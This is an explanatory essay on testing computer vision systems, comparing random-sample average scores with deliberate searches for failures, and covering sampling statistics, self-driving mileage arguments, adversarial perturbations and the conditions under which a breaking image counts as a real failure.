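# Testing Vision Systems by Searching for Their Failures

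## How vision systems are tested and what an average score leaves out

A vision system is a computer program that takes in images and works out what they show. Carmakers use such systems to find pedestrians, and hospitals use them to read scans. Developers usually test a vision system by running it on a large set of images whose right answers they already know and reporting its average score. This is a good way to measure overall performance. A tester who searches for failures instead picks or makes images that the system will probably get wrong, then looks at what the mistakes have in common.

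### What a vision model produces

A vision system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an image into an answer. The form of the answer depends on the task. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced a large collection of labelled photographs, compares the main forms. A classifier gives the whole image one class, such as "dog". A detector draws a bounding box, a rectangle, around each object and names it. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, so a crowd becomes one patch of "person", while instance segmentation marks the pixels of each person separately. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written question and answers in text.

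A single system can now do many vision tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks, which are fixed tests that many developers share. Astra scored 89.1 on object detection, where a model built for that task scored 78.4. On questions about driving scenes, Astra scored 80.8 and people scored 88.1. These figures are averages, so the 80.8 does not show which driving scenes lowered the score.

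The tester also has to decide what counts as a right answer. A predicted class either matches the true one or doesn't, but a predicted box almost never matches exactly. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) compared eight pedestrian detectors and counted a person as found if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. A detector also gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1, and the tester chooses the minimum confidence a box needs to count. The miss rate is then the fraction of pedestrians missed. For one detector, CSP, the overall miss rate on the same photographs was 12.61% when every box counted and 52.23% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 did.

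### Why testers draw the images at random

Developers build a model by adjusting it until its outputs fit the right answers for a collection of images, called the training set. They cannot use the same images to find out how good the model is. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that a model can score perfectly on its training images by memorising them, but would then have to guess at any new image. So developers hold back a second collection, the test set, which the model has not seen.

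Testers want to know how a model would perform on all the images of the kind it will be used on, but there are far too many to try, so they test it on a sample. The test distribution is the source of the test images, together with how often each kind of image appears in it. If testers draw images at random from this distribution, without using the model to choose them, the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate over the whole distribution. This means that the estimates from many repeated samples would average out to the true rate.

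The precision of the measured error rate is easy to calculate. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many images. By the usual approximation, about 10,000 images are enough to estimate any model's true error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A more conservative formula, which does not assume a very large sample, requires about 15,000. The tester needs no theory of how the model might fail and cannot pick images that favor it. A hand-picked test gives up these advantages.

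The guarantee has two conditions. First, the test set must stay fresh. If a developer looks at the score, changes the model and tests again on the same images, the test has influenced the new model, and Dive into Deep Learning warns that the set can then never again be a true test set in the strict sense. Second, the estimate holds only for the test distribution, so photographs taken on dry roads at noon give an estimate only for those conditions. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, but their accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. An average score is therefore better evidence of which of two models is stronger than of how often either will err on the street.

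### The average loss

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, start from the standard formula for this kind of test. In slightly simplified notation it is:

E = (1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of test images, xᵢ is the i-th image, and yᵢ is the right answer for that image. The model f gives the output f(xᵢ), and the loss L measures how badly that output mismatches yᵢ. Σ denotes the sum of the losses over all N images, and dividing it by N gives the mean loss E, which is better when lower.

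The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is then the share of images the model got wrong, and 1 − E is its accuracy. Other losses are larger for a confident wrong answer than for a hesitant one. For each loss, the mean over images from the test distribution is the average-case score.

Every image has the same weight in the sum, 1/N, so a kind of image counts in proportion to how often it appears in the test set. The simple loss is 1 for every wrong answer, regardless of the consequences that answer would have had on a real road.

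### One million ordinary roads and one baby

Shu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an imagined self-driving car. The test set holds one million images of ordinary conditions, in which the car should keep driving, and one image with a baby in front of the car, in which it should stop at once. A policy could ignore the images, always keep driving, and make only one error in 1,000,001, so E would be about 0.000001 and its accuracy 99.9999%.

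A second policy, which does use the images, stops for the baby but also brakes without cause on 100 of the ordinary images. Its accuracy is 99.99%, so a ranking by average score puts it below the first policy, which runs the baby over.

Changing the loss can fix this. Suppose a needless stop still has a loss of 1, but driving at the baby has a loss of c. The average loss is now c/1,000,001 for the car that always drives and 100/1,000,001 for the car that looks, so the car that looks ranks better if c is greater than 100. If c is one million, always driving has the same average loss as always stopping, which is wrong on every ordinary image and right only about the baby. The formula does not determine c, so somebody has to decide how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid one such collision.

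A second difficulty, which no choice of c removes, is that a random test set may not contain the baby at all; the example simply put it there. Suppose that such a scene makes up one in a million of the images on real roads, and that the tester draws 10,000 at random. The chance that even one of them shows the scene is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases c multiplies zero, and the car that always drives gets a perfect score however large c is. In the rare sample that does contain the scene, it appears to make up one image in 10,000, a hundred times its true share. The estimate is unbiased over many samples, but a tester usually has only one, and the estimate from any one sample will be badly off.

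### Errors, failure modes, rare events and worst cases

The baby in the road is a rare event. For the car that never stops, it is also an error, a failure mode and the worst case. In most tests these four do not coincide, and an average score treats them differently.

A random error is a single mistake with no pattern that anyone can describe. For example, a detector might miss one adult on a clear day, but find the same person a moment later and do well on similar scenes. An average score measures how common such errors are, which is most of what there is to know about them, although it doesn't identify the images that went wrong.

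A failure mode is a describable kind of situation in which the system errs repeatedly. One well-documented example is that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found this in all 24 of the best-performing methods it tested. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets, and the miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations, with an average difference of 20.14%. Size is probably part of the reason, since both children and the pedestrians that the detectors missed tended to take up less of the image.

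An overall miss rate can hide a gap between groups. In an invented but plausible example, 5% of the pedestrians in a test set are children, and a detector misses 30% of the children and 10% of the adults. Its overall miss rate is 11%, the same as that of a detector that misses 11% of both groups. To tell the two detectors apart, the tester has to calculate the miss rate for children separately, which requires someone to have thought of age and labelled the images for it.

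*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines error slices as groups of images on which the model's average loss exceeds its overall average by more than a set margin. The groups must also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can make sense of them. Without this requirement, one could put all the model's mistakes in one group, find an error rate of 100% there, and learn nothing about which new images the model will get wrong.

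Vision systems can fail on common images as well as unusual ones. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were biased against pedestrians seen from the side, who made up 31.3% of the roughly 195,000 people in their data. Drivers typically see people crossing the road from this angle. A weakness on such a common view raises the overall miss rate, but nobody can tell from that rate alone where the extra misses come from.

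A rare event is a situation so infrequent in the test distribution that a random sample of practical size will probably contain few or no cases of it. The standard example is a baby sitting in the road. *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) notes that the datasets used to train autonomous vehicles almost never include this case, as part of a broader argument that no dataset can cover the variety of real images. A system may handle a rare event perfectly well, but its average score would be much the same if it didn't.

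Conditions that occur every day, such as night, can also be rare in a test set. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes a method for choosing driving images by the risk in the scene, but even among the 200 images it picked, night and glare were either absent or too scarce to report on.

The worst-case score is the result on the most damaging input within a stated set of allowed inputs. Yuille and Liu reproduce an experiment by Qiu and Yuille in which a detector had to find a sofa in a computer-drawn room from different camera positions. The measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of the boxes it draws are right. The mean over the 14 positions listed is about 0.60, but the score was 0.10 from the worst position, which looked down at a steep angle, and a perfect 1.0 from two others. A detector that scored 0.60 from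 every position would have the same mean. Excluding the steepest views from the allowed set raises the worst-case score to about 0.32, so a worst-case score means little unless the tester states which inputs were allowed.

### Where it fails and how often

Deliberate testing tries to find out where a vision system fails and how often those failures will happen in use, which an average score leaves out.

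A tester who wants to know where a vision system fails does best to look where failures are likely. Shu and colleagues do this with an adversarial examiner, a procedure that uses the results so far to pick each test, aiming to lower the system's score. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* ranks scenes by risk, and failures were much more common in the 200 images it chose than in 200 drawn at random. But the share of failures among images chosen for their difficulty is not the share a car would encounter in ordinary driving, and the paper warns against treating its results for particular conditions as independent estimates of robustness.

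A system's failure probability is the chance that it fails on an input drawn at random from the distribution it will meet in use. For the car that always drives, a single photograph of a baby in the road is enough to show where it fails. Estimating its failure probability also requires knowing how often babies sit in front of cars, which the photograph doesn't show.

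## The argument against relying on random test samples

Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu, vision researchers at Johns Hopkins University, argued that random test samples cannot show how a vision system will cope with the real world, and that testers should focus on its worst cases instead. They made this argument in the 2018 paper *Deep Nets*, in a shorter version titled *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* in The Gradient in 2019, and in a 2021 journal version. One of their premises is that there are too many possible images to sample. This is weaker than it looks, because a few thousand random images measure average performance well however many images are possible. Their conclusion still holds for rare events and worst cases.

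### From missing images to worst cases

Yuille and Liu begin by pointing out that every dataset leaves some things out and shows others in only one kind of setting. In Caltech101, an early dataset, fish were the only objects with water behind them, so a program could find the fish by detecting water. In early datasets of captioned photographs, giraffes appeared only near trees. Programs trained on these photographs left the giraffe out of their captions when there were no trees, even if it was the most prominent thing in the picture. Yuille and Liu accept that bigger datasets have reduced such biases but think that they remain.

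A test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so it has the same gaps. A model that relies on water to find fish will score well if every fish in the test set is in water too. In the lecture slides *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, Yuille warns that scores on such datasets can mislead people about how a system will perform in real conditions.

The missing images may also be the ones where a mistake kills somebody. Yuille and Liu's examples are running over a baby and failing to spot a cancerous tumour. Dangerous situations on the road are often rare because drivers, parents and road builders work to prevent them, though rarity and danger don't always go together.

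Common objects can also appear in rare combinations. In one of Yuille and Liu's examples, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, and the network mistook the monkey for a human and the guitar for a bird. Yuille and Liu explain that people carry guitars more often than monkeys do, and that a jungle is more likely to contain a bird than a guitar. A dataset could contain thousands of monkeys, guitars and jungles without showing all three together.

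To show how fast such combinations multiply, Yuille and Liu consider a graphics program that draws a single object. It has 13 scene parameters, such as the camera position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each can take 1,000 values, the number of different images is:

1,000¹³ = (10³)¹³ = 10³⁹

They estimate that a person sees about 10⁹ images a year, at 30 a second. A computer that tested a billion images every second would need about 3 × 10²² years to test all 10³⁹ images. Those images show only one object in front of a limited number of backgrounds, while a street has many objects, which can stand in different places and partly hide one another.

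Yuille and Liu conclude that random samples will "never be large enough to be representative" of the images a system may encounter. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017), an earlier paper from Yuille's group, makes the same claim about both training and testing. The claim about training may weaken as models get better at handling combinations they have never seen, and the results of Rasheed and colleagues show that general-purpose systems have improved a great deal since 2018. Better models do not weaken the claim about testing, because the chance that a random sample reveals a failure of a given rarity is the same for every model.

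Yuille and Liu then turn to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. A player who expects the most damaging reply picks the move that limits the damage. In testing, the opponent is a tester who chooses the image after seeing how the model behaves.

How often an image occurs affects the average-case score but not the worst-case score, which a single allowed image can decide, however rare it is. Yuille and Liu compare worst-case testing to the way engineers test aircraft, by looking systematically for weak points. Shu and colleagues, including Yuille and Liu, make the narrower claim that the worst case matters more in some sensitive domains, such as driving.

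Searching for the worst case is fairly easy when researchers know what makes a system fail. For example, stereo vision, which works out distance by comparing images from two cameras, has trouble with shiny or textureless surfaces. A tester can vary shine and texture in computer-generated scenes and try every combination on a grid. For most vision tasks, nobody can write such a short list of the causes of failure, so the tester has to search a much larger space.

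Yuille and Liu make an exception for medical images, because an organ's surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always very close to the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In his slides, Yuille describes computed tomography (CT) scans as a restricted domain in which a finite dataset can be representative, and reports that a network for finding pancreatic tumours performed nearly as well as an expert radiologist.

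This exception is about variety, but medical images can include rare or dangerous cases even if they vary little. A sample of scans may miss an unusual type of tumour, just as a sample of roads may miss an unusual obstacle. Yuille and Liu seem to recognise this, since they also give cancer diagnosis as a reason to pay attention to worst cases.

### The number of possible images and the error of an average

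Suppose a model errs on 10% of the images it will process in use. Each image a tester draws at random then has a 10% chance of producing an error, whether there are ten thousand possible images or 10³⁹. The share of errors in the sample will settle near 10% equally fast in both cases.

Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact. It applies to n independent random draws if every loss lies between 0 and 1. Write E for the mean loss in the sample, μ for the true mean over the whole distribution, and t for the margin of error. Then:

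P(|E − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The left side is the probability that the sample mean misses the true mean by at least t. The number of possible images does not appear anywhere. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For 10,000 images this is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So 10,000 random images are enough to estimate any model's accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points, on any distribution. A margin of one point takes about 18,400 images. Dive into Deep Learning gives a lower figure, about 15,000, because it bounds the error in only one direction.

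Whether Yuille and Liu's claim about samples is true therefore depends on what "representative" means. A random sample of ordinary size is representative in that its average is close to the true average, but it does not contain every kind of image. The argument for looking at worst cases depends only on the sample missing some kinds of images. The Gradient version also suggests that average results on a finite dataset may not be meaningful, which is wrong for a random sample from the right distribution.

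A random sample can give an accurate estimate of the average error rate even if every situation is rare. If there are a million kinds of scene, each making up one image in a million, a sample of 10,000 images can include at most 1% of the kinds. If the model fails on 5% of the kinds, about 500 of the sampled images will show an error, and the tester will estimate the error rate correctly without having seen at least 99% of the kinds. But the sample does not show which of the unseen kinds cause errors. It also provides almost no information about failures that are rare in total, such as those of a model that fails on just one of the million kinds.

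The figure of 10³⁹ also depends on how many values each scene parameter can take. With 10 values each instead of 1,000, the program can draw 10¹³ images. Moving a lamp by a thousandth of its range usually leaves the picture almost unchanged, so a large share of the 10³⁹ tests would be near-duplicates. However, a change too small for a person to see can sometimes alter a network's answer.

Hoeffding's inequality does assume that the tester sampled the images at random from the conditions in which the system will be used. Nobody sampled the fish or giraffe images that way. This part of Yuille and Liu's complaint still holds, but it has little to do with the number of possible images. A collection ten times larger, made in the same way, would have the same bias, while a modest random sample of real scenes would not. Collecting images better would fix the problem without a search for worst cases.

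### What a test without failures can rule out

Random sampling runs into trouble when the failures are rare. Let p be the failure probability of a system, and suppose a tester draws n independent images. The chance that the system gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 0.05, a system as bad as p would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so a test without failures is good evidence that the true failure probability is lower than p. Solving for n gives:

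n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 images can claim only that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000. To claim that it is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million images with no failures.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a random sample includes a rare situation. If the situation appears in one image in a million, a random sample of 50,000 images has about a 5% chance of including it (1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰).

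| Random images tested | Failure probability that a test without failures cannot rule out (95% confidence) | Chance that a one-in-a-million situation appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

A situation that appears in one in a million images still matters. A camera that takes 30 images a second for a year takes nearly a billion, and about 1,000 of those will show such a situation. A company with thousands of cars will encounter it constantly.

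Three million video frames, which take about 28 hours to record at 30 frames a second, are not three million independent images. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a system that handles one will probably handle the next. The formula requires separate scenes, which someone has to find and label.

A random sample is even weaker evidence about worst cases. Suppose that all 10³⁹ images in Yuille and Liu's example were equally likely, and that a system got three million random ones right. Its failure probability could still be as high as one in a million, which would leave 10³³ images on which it fails. A bigger sample would lower this number, but no practical sample would bring it near zero. The number of possible images does matter here. A deliberate search is more likely to find one of the failures, and finding one proves that they exist. A search that finds nothing proves much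 less, because it may have covered the wrong images.

### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, counting miles instead of images and deaths instead of wrong answers. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, where people drive nearly three trillion miles a year. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. Driving that far would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

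The number of miles required depends on the desired confidence level. It is about 420 million at 99% confidence and about 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for vehicle parts. These figures assume that the car is in no fatal crashes during the test. If one death occurs, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the car's rate matched that of human drivers, because the test would have to continue until about 96 deaths had occurred.

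Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure. Police reports recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car is no worse than that. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015, less than half a percent of the distance needed to test the death rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that driverless cars cause few enough deaths and injuries to be safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure of 275 million miles and notes that it may therefore be impossible to measure the cars' safety until a great many of them are on the road.

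Ten years later, one company has driven about that far. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million at the end of March, so the cars covered about 50 million miles in three months. This fits the rate of about 4 million a week that Waymo had reported earlier, and at that pace the cars passed 275 million in early July.

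Kalra and Paddock's test also requires that nobody died, so passing that number does not complete it. Waymo's main safety comparison combines fatal and serious-injury crashes. Its cars had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock also used the death rate for all vehicles on all American roads, whereas Waymo's miles come from five urban areas. If human drivers on the streets Waymo uses had half the national death rate, the company would need twice as many miles.

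Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, gives further reasons for caution about such totals. Every software update, and every change in where the cars drive, may invalidate the experience gathered before it. The death rate for human drivers also varies with many factors and is hard to determine. If a company changes its software every few weeks, it may never drive 275 million miles with any one version. Its older miles are still some evidence about the new version, but how much depends on what changed, which a mileage total does not show.

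Ordinary counting can still establish a difference in crash rates over enough miles, as Waymo's figures show. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. Its own cars have 0.67, and chance cannot explain that gap over 271 million miles. The company also counts 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries where it would expect 93 from human drivers. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but they rest on crash reports that it must file with the government and that other researchers can check. The figures describe whole cars, with all their sensors and driving software, so they are weak evidence about any one vision model.

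Waymo collected this evidence after it had put the cars on the streets without human drivers. It calls the figures retrospective validation and uses other methods to decide whether its software is ready. The figures therefore don't contradict Kalra and Paddock's point that cars can drive enough miles to show how safe they are only after release.

### Weighting costs and sampling by group

A defender of ordinary testing can accept these points and still see no need for an adversary. The tester can assign a higher loss to errors that matter more and deliberately collect more examples of situations that are too rare in a random sample.

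Weighting makes an average reflect the harm done, but also makes it much harder to measure. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If the worst error has a loss of one million instead of 1, the margin for 10,000 images grows from 0.0136 to about 13,600. A system that always fails in a one-in-a-million situation has an average loss of only about 1 from those failures, so a margin that wide makes the measurement useless. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary here because it allows for the worst possible spread of losses. But even with the actual spread, measuring that loss to within half its value would take about 15 million random images, and only about 15 of them would show the situation.

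Sampling by group works better. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the images into groups, draws a set number at random from each, and multiplies each group's error rate by the group's true share:

overall error rate = Σ (share of group g) × (error rate in group g)

Suppose images of pedestrians at night make up 1% of a test distribution. A random sample of 10,000 images will contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the error rate for that group to within about 14 percentage points. If the tester draws 1,000 such images instead, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, and weighting each group by its share of the distribution still gives a correct overall average. This method needs no search, and it gives an error rate, which a collection of images that the system gets wrong does not.

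But the tester has to name the groups beforehand, and the number of groups grows quickly as conditions are combined. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a scene (is it night, is it raining, is a child present) define 2²⁰, or about a million, groups. At 100 images per group, the test would need about 100 million images, many of which nobody could find. This is a better version of Yuille and Liu's argument than the one based on 10³⁹ images, because the tester wants a separate answer for each group instead of one average over all of them.

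How much this matters depends on how many conditions have to coincide before a system fails. If two are always enough, stratified sampling could cover every case, since 190 pairs of questions with four combinations of answers each make only 760 combinations. But the example of the monkey, the guitar and the jungle suggests that some failures take at least three conditions, and nobody would have thought to ask about the guitar. A search is most useful for failures of this kind. Once it has found one, the tester can define a new group for it and sample that group in the ordinary way.

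### Accuracy on new kinds of images

Another defence of the average is that it helps predict how models will perform on images from a different source. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models' performance on images like those they had trained on with their performance after a distribution shift, a change in the source of the images. Models that did better on the familiar images generally did better on the shifted ones too. The correlation was strong for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, and for satellite images, pictures of wildlife, and a task with computer-drawn objects. It held across different model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training.

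This is a real problem for anyone who thinks that average scores mean nothing outside the dataset. A developer choosing between two models without knowing exactly where people will use them has good reason to take the one with the higher average. Much progress in computer vision has come from choosing models this way.

Accuracies do not carry over between datasets as well as rankings do, so a test score is more useful for choosing the better model than for deciding whether that model is good enough. The two scores that Miller and colleagues compare, one on the original test set and one on a shifted test set, are also averages. A situation that occurs once in a million images will probably be missing from both sets, so a strong correlation between the scores does not show how a model handles it.

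Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including some of the artificial changes in a dataset called CIFAR-10-C and a medical task, classifying images of tissue. The medical result fits poorly with Yuille and Liu's exception. Tissue images vary little in context, yet a model's score on familiar images predicted its score on unfamiliar ones less well than it did for wildlife photographs. Limited variety in context evidently does not guarantee that a result from one set of medical images will hold for another.

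### Choosing a system by its worst case

Yuille and Liu go too far in recommending attention to worst cases "instead of" average cases. If every error has a loss of 1, a system that fails on even one allowed image has a worst-case score of 1. Nearly every system will fail on at least one image if the allowed set is large enough. A detector that errs on one image in ten then gets the same worst-case score as one that errs on one in a million, although anybody would prefer the second.

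Considering the consequences of failures doesn't solve this. A car that never moves will never run anyone over, and its worst failure is to stay stopped unnecessarily. Judged by its worst case, it is at least as good as any car that drives and sometimes brakes needlessly, even though it would be clear from its average score that it is useless.

One compromise is to average the results within each named situation and compare systems by their lowest average. A detector that misses 30% of children at night then ranks below one that misses 12%, a difference that would be hidden if each were judged by its single worst image, since both miss some. This method still prevents good results on common scenes from hiding bad results on rare ones. However, testers must know about each situation in advance and have enough images of it to measure an average.

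Another option is to limit which inputs count. Leaving out the steepest camera angles raised the sofa detector's worst-case score. Whether that is fair depends on where the camera will be. A household robot on the floor will never see the sofa from near the ceiling, but a security camera might see it only from there. Failure on an image that a person could not interpret either is a poor reason to reject a system.

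## When an image that breaks a model counts as a real failure

A search for failures produces images that the system got wrong, but not all of them are good evidence of how the system will behave in use. A breaking image counts as a real failure if it meets three conditions:

- A person who looks at the image still gives the right answer.
- The situation could occur in the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system has to work.
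- The picture resembles what a real camera would record.

An image that fails one of these conditions can still be a useful hint. If a detector misses a crudely drawn child beside a parked van, the tester can put a child-sized dummy beside a real van and see whether the detector misses that too.

### What goes wrong without each condition

Ordinary software can reject a bad input, such as a negative number given to a square-root function. An image classifier usually has no such check, so an animal classifier will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore counts a test image as valid only if a human expert can confidently give it one of the allowed labels. Without this condition, a tester could produce any number of "errors" from pictures of cars or random static.

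The expected label must also be correct for the image after it has been changed. Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, so a classifier that answers "9" is correct, even if the file is still labeled "6". *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) presents a benchmark built around images whose meaning can change when they are rotated 180 degrees.

For some tasks the person judging the image has to be an expert, and for others only a further measurement, such as a biopsy, can settle the answer. An image that nobody can read, such as one with fog too thick for anyone to find the pedestrian, is not a fair test of a pedestrian detector. But a car that drives into that fog at full speed has still failed, because it should have slowed down.

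If testers ignore the operating domain, they will report failures that can never happen in use, and developers may spend time on fixes that make the model less accurate on ordinary images. The condition excludes only impossible situations, so rare ones still count. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions stop signs that blow over in the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A car could encounter these situations even though they may well be missing from the test set.

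Without the condition about cameras, a failure may come from how the picture was made. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on simulated tests, uses the term "false alarm" for a simulated failure that does not reproduce in reality, and warns that such failures lead engineers to investigate faults in the simulator. The opposite error is false confidence, when a simulator is too easy and misses a real fault.

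*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has people judge separately whether an image's original label still holds and how realistic the image looks, because an object can be easy to recognize in an image that looks nothing like a photograph. People can also answer that they are unsure. The paper notes that a cartoon-like image may show the object clearly and arguably still not be a valid test.

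### Four hard cases

| Breaking image | Would a person answer correctly? | Could it occur in use? | Does it resemble a camera image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with an imperceptible change to its pixels | Yes | Only if someone makes the change | To a person, yes |
| Guitar pasted onto a monkey in a jungle | Yes | Yes, but very rarely | Doubtful, because of the pasted edges |
| Elephant pasted into a living room | Yes | Hardly ever | Doubtful, because of the pasted edges |
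| Computer-drawn bus lying on its side | Probably | Yes, after a crash | Depends on the drawing |

**The imperceptible change.** An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to cause an error. In the usual version, the attacker starts with an image x whose right answer is y and looks for the change δ that raises the loss most:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with the size of δ below a limit ε

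The limit is meant to keep the change invisible, but it poorly reflects what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would have to make undetectable changes to an image, and found no convincing case. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind. Spammers can draw an image from scratch. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A fallen sign is also a better safety test, because signs can fall without an attacker.

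Protection against tiny changes may not help with larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. When they changed only the background pixels, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, typically within about six tries. They add that a defence which raises the ordinary error rate helps an attacker who submits normal images until the model misreads one.

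An imperceptible perturbation therefore counts as a real failure when an attacker can alter the digital image before the model receives it and has a reason to hide the change. It doesn't count as one in most tests of a car's vision, though it may still teach researchers something about how networks work. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, defends such studies as basic research.

A person has no trouble with the picture of the monkey with the guitar, and a real monkey could pick up a guitar. Whether the mistake matters depends on the system, since a photo-sorting program could easily receive such an image and a car's camera almost certainly won't. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* also shows a monkey with a motorbike pasted over it and another with a bicycle. The network mistook the monkey for a human both times, so the guitar was not the only object that caused the mistake.

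All three objects are things that people often hold or ride, which is consistent with the network relying too much on context. But each object also hides part of the monkey, and three pictures are not enough to separate these causes or estimate an error rate. A photograph of a real monkey holding a real guitar would be better evidence than any of these pictures.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many different positions in an image of a living room. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labeled the elephant a chair. The detector also sometimes stopped detecting other objects, such as a cup and a book.

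They then measured the effect by moving pasted objects across 29 images in small steps and comparing the detections before and after. By a fairly lenient measure, the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered the original ones. The figure fell to 4.5% when they counted only positions where it covered none of the objects detected before. That is still strange, since those objects had not changed.

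The cut-out has abrupt edges that real photographs may not contain, and Rosenfeld and colleagues list this as a possible cause of the errors. They also copied objects within the same photograph and saw similar errors. For example, the detector mistook a cow's foot near a television for a remote control. These errors rule out the unfamiliar pairing of objects as the only cause, but the copied objects have cut edges too.

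*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to street photographs, which should blend them in better than pasting does. Grounding DINO, a newer detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes, still missed some of them. The misses depended more on where the object was than on what it was. Cut edges are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the failures with pasted objects, although generated objects may have flaws of their own.

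An image of a bus on its side is a fair test, however rare the situation, because buses overturn in crashes and a car that comes upon one must not drive into it. A bus hanging upside down in mid-air would not be a fair test, even though a person could still name it. If the bus is computer-drawn, the tester also has to show that the drawing didn't cause the failure. Researchers can measure whether people recognise objects at such angles.

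### People and models on objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested 24 people and a range of AI models on the same 147 images. The images showed computer-rendered objects of 51 kinds, either upright or rotated, with no background. The people and models chose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%.

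Half the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering noise pattern immediately followed each image and cut short further processing. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit.

| Who took the test | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
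| Five vision networks (mean) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with no time limit took about two seconds on average and recognised rotated objects as accurately as upright ones. With 40 milliseconds to look, they did about as badly as the vision networks. Whether a person "still gives the right answer" therefore depends on the viewing time, which a tester should state. For a program that sorts photographs, unlimited time is a reasonable standard. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 28 metres in two seconds, so a driver may have to react sooner.

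The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to help pick the rotated images, and it had got 45 of the 96 wrong. On the other 51, the five vision networks averaged 80.0%, while people with no time limit were right nearly every time. The gap between networks and people is real, but 67.1% doesn't estimate how well networks do on objects at random angles.

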